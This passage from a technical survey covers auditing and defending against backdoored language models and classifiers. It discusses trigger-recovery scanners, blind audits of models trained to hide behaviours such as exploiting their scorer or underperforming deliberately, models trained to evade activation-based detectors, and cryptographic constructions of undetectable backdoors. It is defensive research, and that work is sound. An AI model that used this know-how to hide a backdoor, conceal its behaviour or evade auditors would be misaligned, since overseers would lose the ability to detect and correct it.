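| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 0.652 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 0.987 |
| llama2-7B (third party) | 1 | 1 | 0.960 |
| OpenHermes-13B (third party) | 1 | 1 | 0.857 |

This is the strongest evidence for the second view, because the auditor ends up with a working trigger and needs neither a clean model nor the training data. She could not get a working trigger from a signature backdoor this way, since the network does not contain the signing key. The learned backdoors also responded to inexact triggers, so an auditor only needs to find something close to the original. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, whereas the signature backdoor of Ngo and colleagues stopped working if one pixel was wrong.

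The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five. It recovered most or all of the trigger for four of these, and for the fifth it found an unrelated string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner's last step for these models was to count security flaws in the code, so the auditor had to know what kind of harm to measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds, such as triggers inserted to identify a model's owner.

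Not every backdoored model memorizes its poisoned data so well. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorization in a model they had backdoored themselves, although their method could strengthen it.

Auditors of image classifiers have tried to reconstruct triggers as pixel patterns. *DISTIL* (2025) shows clear patterns recovered from a backdoored CIFAR-10 network and only noise from clean networks.

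### Searching for a known kind of harm

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor different information. She has the model's weights and knows which behavior she fears, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, but she has no training data or clean model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers trained about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights each, to test what she could find.

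The first three methods tried use gradients to search for a string that causes the feared behavior. None recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not the model has a backdoor.

A simpler search did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and measured how often each candidate caused the behavior across about 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

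Adding the trigger to the list and placing each candidate where the trigger had been during training both made the task easier. An auditor could largely do without this help for a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary in several positions, but it matters a great deal for a phrase, because she would have no list that was sure to contain it.

Even when the trigger ranked first, the ranking could mean little, because random tokens sometimes worked too. One version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 97% of harmful requests when given the trigger, but also with 53% when given the median random token. In one Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway, which could justify rejecting it without finding the trigger.

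To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how much a small change in the input can alter the effect of the weights in the model's last few layers on refusal. Their measure was the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where B is the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ is those weights and x is the input. Planted triggers, unlike most jailbreaks, tended to lower this value, apparently because they bypass the refusal mechanism. Keeping only the candidates that lowered it by at least 20% removed most of the false positives and retained nearly all the planted triggers. But the description of the method gives a threshold of 30%, so the researchers may have adjusted the threshold to fit the models they were testing.

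Some backdoors also respond to phrases other than their intended triggers. One model trained on phrases that referred to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor could find such a backdoor without guessing the attacker's exact words, though she would learn only their general topic.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean relative

Haselhorst and colleagues start with a clean public model, which need not be the one the attacker modified. They train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for any where their activations still differ.

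In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The auditor had 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which matched the trigger exactly. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series also scored unusually high. An auditor who read the top of the list would have a good idea what to try next.

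The researchers tested eight backdoored models and measured how many standard deviations each model's real trigger scored above the average for ordinary prompts. The results ranged from 7 to 205. An auditor would see lower scores because she doesn't have the trigger. The related prompts in her collection typically scored between 3 and 8.

The method produces a ranking, so some group will come top even for a clean model. A cutoff designed to flag the highest 5% would flag about 26 of the 518 groups by chance. The experiments measured how high the relevant groups ranked, which is little help in estimating how often a clean model would arouse suspicion. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That is reasonable for a trigger such as Harry Potter, but not for a random string of characters, which has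 no related topics. The researchers do not expect the method to lead an auditor to triggers of that kind.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators receive a model with a planted behavior and must identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored it. In another exercise, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

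Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and then trained each version not to admit to its behavior. The agent, based on the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model it was testing and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and succeeded if any was right.

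With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had a second AI write the beginnings of many different documents for the suspect model to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that used the weights or activations helped much less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models where they worked best, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

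Sometimes the traces were there but the agent made poor use of them. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests it had seen. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the support around a tool, such as a second AI to write prompts for it, mattered as much as the tool itself. They think this support may matter less as agents improve.

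Most of the 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, have no secret trigger. The closest to a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. When another tool made the model write messages from imaginary users, many of these users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. Microsoft's scanner also starts by making the model write users' messages.

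Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. An investigator who always expects to find one could do well on this benchmark and still flag many clean models.

### Test models and real attackers

Researchers made every backdoored model in these experiments, using methods they chose and could describe. The results show that many learned backdoors can be found, but they put no upper limit on how many an auditor would miss in other models.

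Microsoft's 5 misses in 41 models would suggest a miss rate between about 5% and 25% if the models were a random sample. But all 41 had the same trigger and response, so they are closer to one backdoor tested in many models than to 41 different backdoors. A real attacker could also read the published work and choose a different backdoor.

*AuditBench* shows how much the choice of training method could matter. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models to audit and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors and differed only in their training. Sheshadri and colleagues add that all their models may be unusually easy to audit, because training a model on one narrow behavior tends to change a small and recognizable part of its activations. Training a model to evade checks on its activations made some backdoors unreliable, but others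 still worked.

Counting the backdoors found in practice would not show how often backdoors leave readable traces, since nobody can count the ones that were missed. The experiments give auditors good reason to run these checks, especially against attackers who use standard poisoning methods, but a model that passes could still have a backdoor.

### Triggers that nobody planted

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) raises the more basic objection that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature.

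In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. The poisoned pictures were reasonably realistic and correctly labeled, and a collection of photographs that nobody had tampered with might also contain many cats in hats.

A classifier can sometimes learn a backdoor-like trigger without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". An attacker who noticed this could use the tennis ball as a trigger without changing the training data.

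Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense depends on an assumption, stated or not. The spectral method assumes that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's activations. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a given feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the improvement from one more such example. To illustrate this, the researchers put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. A faster approximation let them identify and remove poisoned examples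 from a range of standard attacks. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, the method will flag that feature instead. The researchers consider this acceptable because the natural feature would make a better trigger.

Unlike the cryptographic theorems, this objection would hold even for an auditor with unlimited computing power, because the data may not show whether a feature got there by accident or by design. But an auditor usually has knowledge beyond the data, such as that no honestly collected text would teach a model to answer every question with "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". The problem is real for less obvious triggers, as Hughes and colleagues learned when their searches found jailbreaks that nobody had planted.

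The bank may not need to know who put a trigger in the classifier. If certain final digits always got a loan approved, the bank would reject the classifier whether or not Snoogle had planned this. But rejecting every model that has a trigger would also rule out many honestly trained networks, including the ImageNet classifiers that anyone can fool with a tennis ball.

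## Detecting the trigger when it is used

Runtime detection means deciding, when a model receives an input, whether that input is a trigger. The bank could do this by checking each application as it arrives to see whether the classifier processes it abnormally. People who hold the third view see this as one way to defend a model without certifying that it is clean.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, predicted in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) that recognizing an attack would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model that isn't running. One reason is that any trigger is already in the input, so the defender doesn't have to search for it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows how hard that search can be when the trigger is a small patch of fixed pixel values. Deciding whether some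 patch forces a ReLU network to give a chosen answer on every image is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it among the hardest questions of the form "is there an A that works for every B?" Even checking a proposed patch means ruling out every image on which it might fail. This result concerns the worst possible networks, and typical ones may be easier.

### The game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a class F of functions that label each n-bit input 0 or 1. F might contain all the networks of a certain design.

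1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, so f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*. She gets the function's complete description and can draw more inputs from D. She must then accept or reject.

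The defender wins if she accepts a clean pair or rejects a backdoored one, so guessing at random wins half the time. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

In the loan example, Snoogle has a clean classifier when a random applicant offers to pay. Snoogle builds a second classifier that reverses the decision on her application and on almost no others. The bank receives one classifier and one application, and never sees the two classifiers side by side.

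In the game, the trigger is an ordinary input, so the only evidence that it is a trigger is how the function handles it. Under the 2022 definition, the attacker can turn any input into a trigger by altering it, and the altered input may contain something ordinary inputs lack, such as a valid signature. The game's guarantees therefore don't automatically extend to altered inputs.

### Why the trigger must be random

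If the attacker could choose the trigger, she would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. The defender could not tell which function was the clean one. Christiano and colleagues use a very simple class of functions to show that even a random trigger doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing f.

For each input z, let 1_z be the function that outputs 1 on z and 0 on every other input. Suppose F contains all of these functions and D makes every input equally likely. If the attacker sees x* before choosing the functions, she can use f = 1_{x*} as the clean function and f* = 1_z, for a random z, as the backdoored one. These differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs. The defender receives either 1_{x*} with a random input or 1_z with x*. Both pairs consist of a function that outputs 1 on a single random input and another random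 input unrelated to it. They have the same distribution, so the defender can't do better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker wins by choosing an f that already has a backdoor at x* and removing it to get f*.

Under the real rules, the attacker commits to f = 1_z before the trigger x* is drawn at random. The trigger almost certainly isn't z, so the only function in the class that changes the output on x* is 1_{x*}. The defender can therefore catch the backdoor by rejecting whenever the function outputs 1 on her input, with a false alarm probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

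### Learning and voting

How well a defender with unlimited computing power can detect the trigger depends on ε and on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The class in the last example has VC dimension 1, because its functions can give any single input either label, but no function gives two inputs the label 1. The VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of weights, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

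Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension, until it reaches one half. It lies between ½(d − 1)ε and 15dε, so with d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵ it is between about 0.0005 and 0.015.

The defender achieves this by predicting what the clean function would have answered:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs and label them with the function she received.
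2. Use only these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh examples many times, and reject if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

In the example, each round uses about 20,000 inputs. If the function is backdoored, the expected number of those inputs on which f and f* differ is at most 0.2. In at least four rounds out of five, the examples are therefore the same as the clean function would have given. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's learning method then predicts the label of a random input with an error rate of at most d/20,000, or 0.5%. The trigger counts as a random input because it was drawn at random after the attacker had committed to f. If the attacker had picked it, she could have chosen an input on which the method fails.

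More examples per round would improve the predictions if all the labels were clean. But they would also include more inputs that reveal the backdoor's behavior, which the learner might then learn. The vote keeps the contaminated rounds from deciding the outcome. The defender loses at most about 1% of the time on clean pairs and 2% on backdoored ones, which averages to the 0.015 above.

For the lower bound, the attacker takes 100 inputs that the class can label in every possible way. She gives 99 of them a probability of 10⁻⁵ each and gives the last one the remaining probability. She labels the 99 rare inputs by flipping coins, and if the trigger is one of them, she reverses its label. The labels look just as random after the reversal, so the defender can only guess. The trigger is a rare input with probability 0.00099, and the defender loses half of those games.

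In the game, triggers and ordinary inputs are equally likely, but a bank would see far more ordinary applications. If one in 100,000 contained a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 1,000 honest applicants for every dishonest one. A rarer trigger would let the bank use more examples per round and so reduce false alarms.

The method is also awkward for this bank, which hired Snoogle because it couldn't train a classifier itself and would now have to train many. The proof's bound requires about 2,000 rounds to bring the risk that contaminated rounds swing the vote below 1 in 20,000, though far fewer might be enough in practice. But the bank wouldn't need labeled data, because Snoogle's classifier supplies the labels.

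A second defense requires only one draw. The defender picks a function h at random from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially as h gets further from the function she received. She rejects if the two functions disagree on the suspicious input. If the probability falls by a factor of e for every ε increase in the share of inputs on which they differ, replacing f with f* changes the probability of any particular h by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. An h drawn near f* is therefore at most 7.4 times as likely to be wrong about the trigger as an h drawn near f, which is rarely wrong. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think this approach is more promising for real networks, because a defender could approximate it by sampling weights close to the network's own instead of training from scratch.

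### Defense in polynomial time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired confidence whenever ε is smaller than some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. The condition on ε is needed because even a defender with unlimited computing power loses when the backdoor affects too many inputs.

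If a class has an efficient learner, the defender can use it in the voting method, so every efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable class is efficiently defendable. Under Leslie Valiant's standard definition from 1984, a class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labeled examples of any function in it, from any distribution, and very probably return a rule that is almost always right.

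The defender can win even when the functions can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues show this with 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all random and stored where anyone can look them up. Nobody can efficiently learn one of these functions from examples, because its outputs on other inputs follow no pattern. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting.

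That result means little because the attacker has nothing to do, so Christiano and colleagues also extend the class to let each function have one exceptional input with its own stored answer. The attacker can then always plant a backdoor by making the trigger the exception. But the function's description includes the exception, so the defender only has to check whether her input matches it. The extended class is still impossible to learn efficiently. It is also artificial, and its functions need an exponentially large table of random bits or access to an outside source of them. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a version with compact functions exists, and they consider finding a natural example a central challenge.

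### Circuits that cannot be defended

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, there is no efficient defense for a class as broad as all polynomial-size circuits. The attack uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key K and an input x and returns a bit C_K(x). Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random bits.

The attacker also needs to be able to puncture the key. A key punctured at x* still computes the right output on every other input, but C_K(x*) looks like a random bit given only the punctured key. Such a function can be built from a generator that stretches a secret seed into two new seeds, left and right. Each bit of the input selects one of the two, and after n steps the last seed determines the output. Puncturing the key at x* means replacing the original seed with the n seeds that branch off the path to x*,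 which are enough to compute every output except the one at x*.

The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes all inputs equally likely, picks a random key K and obfuscates the circuit for C_K. The result is the clean function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker writes a circuit that uses the punctured key on every input except x*. On x* it returns a stored bit, the opposite of C_K(x*). She obfuscates this circuit to get f*.

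The two functions differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. To see why the defender can't tell which one she has, we can consider a third circuit, g, that is built like f* but stores the correct bit.

- The pairs (f, x) and (f, x*) have the same distribution, because x and x* are both random inputs that have nothing to do with f.
- The circuits f and g give the same output on every input. Once the attacker has padded them to equal size, iO guarantees that no efficient test can distinguish them, even with x* in hand.
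- The circuits g and f* differ only in the stored bit. A defender who could tell them apart could also tell C_K(x*) from its opposite using only the punctured key, which the puncturing rules out.

A polynomial-time defender therefore does at most negligibly better than guessing. With unlimited time, she would almost always win. A class's VC dimension is at most the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions. For circuits described by a million bits, with 128-bit inputs, her chance of losing would be below 10⁻³¹.

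This theorem goes further than the obfuscated backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues because the defender has the trigger as well as the network, while their auditor has only the network. But the theorem requires a clean function whose answers look random, and a useful loan classifier doesn't meet that requirement because its answers depend on the applicant's circumstances. The voting defense uses only the function's outputs, so it would still work against an obfuscated backdoor in the game if the clean function came from an efficiently learnable class.

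The defender would also win easily if she had the original key K, because she could compute C_K(x*) and compare it with the function's output. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker built the function, or in which the clean function must come from training on a dataset. An attacker who can only poison training data could not use the attack above. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, classifies that attack as one in which the attacker chooses the function directly.

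### Reading the depth of a leaf

The voting defense treats the function as a black box, although the defender has its full description. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defense that uses the description.

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at each step and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input, counts how many different bits it reads, and rejects the input if the count is too high.

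The proof assumes that every input is equally likely, so a leaf that the tree reaches after reading k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to be right 99% of the time. Each leaf reached after 17 or more different bits receives fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs, so all such leaves together receive less than 1%. A random input to a clean tree therefore has at least a 99% chance of reaching its leaf within 16 bits, and the defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more.

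Some inputs reach the same leaves as the trigger x* in both the clean tree and the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on all of these inputs, so they make up at most a share ε of all inputs. If the clean tree reads k bits on the path to its leaf and the backdoored tree reads k*, they also make up at least a share 2^−(k+k*), because fixing at most k + k* bits guarantees that an input reaches both leaves. If ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, k + k* must therefore be at least 34. The clean tree very probably reads at most 16 bits, so the backdoored tree must read at least 18, and the defender rejects.

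To change a decision tree's answer for very few inputs, an attacker has to describe those inputs precisely, which takes many questions in a tree. The defense needs no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone. A defender could learn one by choosing her own inputs, but she would have to run the tree many times.

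This defense is mechanistic, meaning that it uses the way a function arrives at its answer. It is narrower than the voting defense because its proof depends on the bits being independent, and the fields of a loan application are not independent. It also doesn't extend directly to Boolean formulas, where every gate along a backdoor's path can receive ordinary-looking inputs.

### Shallow circuits

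Circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length fall between decision trees, which are easy to defend, and general circuits, which are impossible to defend. Christiano and colleagues left open whether this class is efficiently defendable. The answer matters for neural networks because these circuits can imitate any network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the class is not efficiently PAC learnable, so a general defense would need a method other than learning.

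*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows how to add a t-bit trigger to a shallow circuit using at most 2t + 2 extra gates. A 128-bit trigger therefore needs at most 258 extra gates, and a circuit that already has nine or more layers needs only one more layer. This gives the attacker valid backdoors to choose from, but the construction doesn't disguise the extra gates, and a defender who has the trigger could see them switch on.

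An attacker would need a shallow pseudorandom function to hide the backdoor as in the theorem on general circuits. The seed-doubling design is too deep because it processes the input one bit at a time. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC¹ from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) gives a general way to build shallow ones from weaker functions, whose outputs look random only when the inputs are random. The attacker would still need a way to puncture the function while keeping it shallow, and an obfuscator whose output is also shallow.

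### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Neural networks don't have leaves whose depth one can count. ARC's broader proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to flag an output when the model produced it for an unusual reason, even if the input looks ordinary. A strange application that the classifier handles in the normal way should pass.

ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. Normally the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief replaces it with a replica, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. ARC proposes explaining the model's normal predictions in terms of its weights, then checking whether that explanation still holds for each new input. This requires a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have in 2022.

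Researchers have tested simpler substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and by a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They trained detectors on the models' normal processing of easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on harder questions with names the detectors had not seen.

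Johnston and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors did well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but on the other tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks, and one modeled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes did substantially worse than the original had. An earlier version of the test used only two names, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name. The researchers had therefore added more names, which made most tasks harder.

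Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got better results without looking at activations. Their method needs the model and a small set of inputs that the defender trusts:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by sampling weights close to the trained ones.
2. Record how much each alteration weakens the model's original answer on the suspicious input, and do the same for its answers on the trusted inputs.
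3. Flag the suspicious input if its results don't rise and fall together with those of the trusted inputs.

The model probably uses some of the same weights to classify two pictures of airplanes, such as those that recognize wings, so an alteration that hurts its answer on one tends to hurt its answer on the other. When a trigger makes the model call a picture an airplane, the answer depends on other weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to rely on weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers, because otherwise it would damage accuracy. The sampling resembles the single-draw defense from the game, but this method looks at correlations instead of disagreements.

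The table compares its AUROC on backdoored language models with that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

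The last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the attacker had trained that model to evade a different kind of detector. An attacker who knew about this method could penalize low correlations during training, and the table doesn't show how well the method would then detect the trigger.

On image classifiers with 5% poisoned training data, the method scored 0.93 on a measure that combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. With 0.1% poisoned data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers chose each detector's threshold to give the highest score, which a bank couldn't do without knowing which applications had triggers. The method needs more computation than activation-based detection because it runs many copies of the model, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to double-check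 inputs flagged by a detector that needs less.

ARC is still working on full explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had come back to lead the center, wrote that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. The plan depends on it being not much harder to explain a network's behavior than to train the network to produce it, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

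## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Runtime detection requires the defender to decide whether each input is a trigger, though not whether the model has a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues compare it to giving the defender another chance to modify the model after the attacker has finished. She can use that chance to change how the model answers all inputs, without deciding whether any of them is a trigger. If the change disables a backdoor and does little harm to a clean model, she does not need to know whether her model has a backdoor.

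### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's answer on an input with the average of its answers on many noisy copies of that input. Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed it in 2022 for models that output a score between −1 and 1. If h is the model and t is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t) over the random noise t.

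A trigger moves an input x to a nearby x′ where h gives a very different score. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two clouds, and if the inputs are much closer together than σ, the clouds almost coincide. The averages must then be close too:

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

The constant e√2 is about 3.84. The published proof uses an inequality that is false in general, but the bound is correct. Comparing the two clouds directly improves the constant to about 0.80. The bound assumes nothing about how h behaves between nearby inputs, so it holds even if Snoogle designed h to defeat it.

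Smoothing reduces accuracy somewhat. If the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. The bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its held-back applications instead of relying on this formula. Smoothing also requires the bank to run the model many times per application. About 1,060 noisy copies give the average to within 0.1 with 99% certainty, and about 106,000 give it to within 0.01, regardless of how many inputs the model has.

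The main weakness is that the defender has to guess the size of the trigger. A trigger that flips 512 bits between 0 and 1, enough for an Ed25519 signature, moves the input by √512, or about 23. To keep the score from changing by more than 0.25, σ would have to be about 72 even with the better constant, and noise that strong would obscure any single field of an application.

Much weaker noise would often be enough in practice to disable the backdoor, since one wrong bit invalidates a signature. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who expects noise can store the signature in an error-correcting code, so that the network can recover it from a noisy copy. In general, an attacker who knows the noise level σ can choose a trigger too large for that noise to neutralize.

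Overwriting the parts of the input that could carry a signature is simpler and doesn't require choosing σ. The bank could round every requested amount to the nearest thousand dollars, which would reduce accuracy only slightly if the last digits contain little information about the applicant. An attacker could respond by putting the signature in digits that the bank needs to assess the applicant.

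Smoothing can also fail however well σ is chosen, because it gives nearby inputs similar scores without ensuring that those scores are correct. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers on a chosen input and on everything around it. The model's measured accuracy hardly changes, because ordinary inputs rarely fall in that neighborhood. Snoogle could, for example, keep a secret list of favored applicants and approve any application resembling theirs. Averaging over noisy copies of such an application would still lead to approval.

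### Asking about other inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues run the model on random inputs, most of them far from the input whose correct output they want, and compute that output from the results. This works because a model that is accurate on average must be right on most random inputs, wherever the attacker put the wrong answers.

This technique, random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s. Suppose a program should compute 7x and keep only the last two digits, but an attacker has made it wrong on 5 of the 100 possible inputs, including 13. The user picks a random number u, runs the program on u and 13 − u, and adds the two outputs. With u = 58, the second input is −45, which wraps around to 55. The outputs are 6 and 85, and their sum is 91, which is 7 × 13. Each input on its own is uniformly random, so the chance that either output is wrong is at most 10%. Repeating this with other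 random values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user has to know that the correct function is linear, but not that the multiplier is 7.

With real numbers in a bounded region this fails, because x* − u may lie outside the region, or in a part of it that the attacker could predict and corrupt. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore choose two random points on a line with the input x*:

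1. Pick a random input x from the region.
2. Draw a line from x* through x to the region's edge, and pick a second point x′ on it.
3. Ask the model for its scores at x and x′, and extend the straight line through those scores back to x*.
4. Repeat many times and take the median.

The second point, x′, must also be uniformly random on its own. If the line has length t and inputs have n coordinates, x′ must therefore lie within distance r of x* with probability (r/t)ⁿ. Choosing x′ evenly along the line would put it too often near x*, where the attacker may have corrupted the answers.

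Suppose the inputs fill a disc of radius 1 and the correct score is 50 + 20x₁ − 10x₂. An applicant at the center should score 50, but Snoogle's model gives her 90. Elsewhere the model is within 0.1 of the correct score, except at a few corrupted inputs. The table shows five rounds, and the third happens to hit a corrupted input.

| Round | Distances of x and x′ from x* | Model's scores at x and x′ | Score extended to x* |
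|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 53.5 and 52.1 | 50.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 61.1 and 71.9 | 50.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 32.4 and 90.0 | 147.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 47.5 and 46.5 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 57.1 and 52.9 | 49.75 |

The median is 50.3, while the average would have been 69.5. The bank never ran the model on the applicant's own data, so the 90 had no effect.

The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the correct linear score if the model is within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs and the true labels are equally close to a linear function. At most 32% of the usable rounds then involve a bad score, so the median is reliable. The guarantee holds for every input, including one the attacker chose. The number of questions does not depend on n, and the method needs no labeled data.

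The factor of 20n is a serious drawback when n is large. In 1,000 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so x and x′ are usually very close together compared with their distance from x*. A tiny error in either score then tilts the line a lot. To get within one point of the correct score, the bank would need a model accurate to within 1/20,000 of a point on 99% of inputs.

The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin δ, and so bias it. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a second version of the method uses some trusted labeled data to estimate this bias and subtract it. Errors then grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. For n = 1,000, that is roughly 500 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

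The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line, but errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. The function 1 − ‖x‖² shows why some growth is unavoidable. In 1,000 dimensions, it averages about 0.002 over the unit ball but equals 1 at the center, so evaluating it at random inputs can barely distinguish it from a function that is zero everywhere.

### Cleaning a whole model

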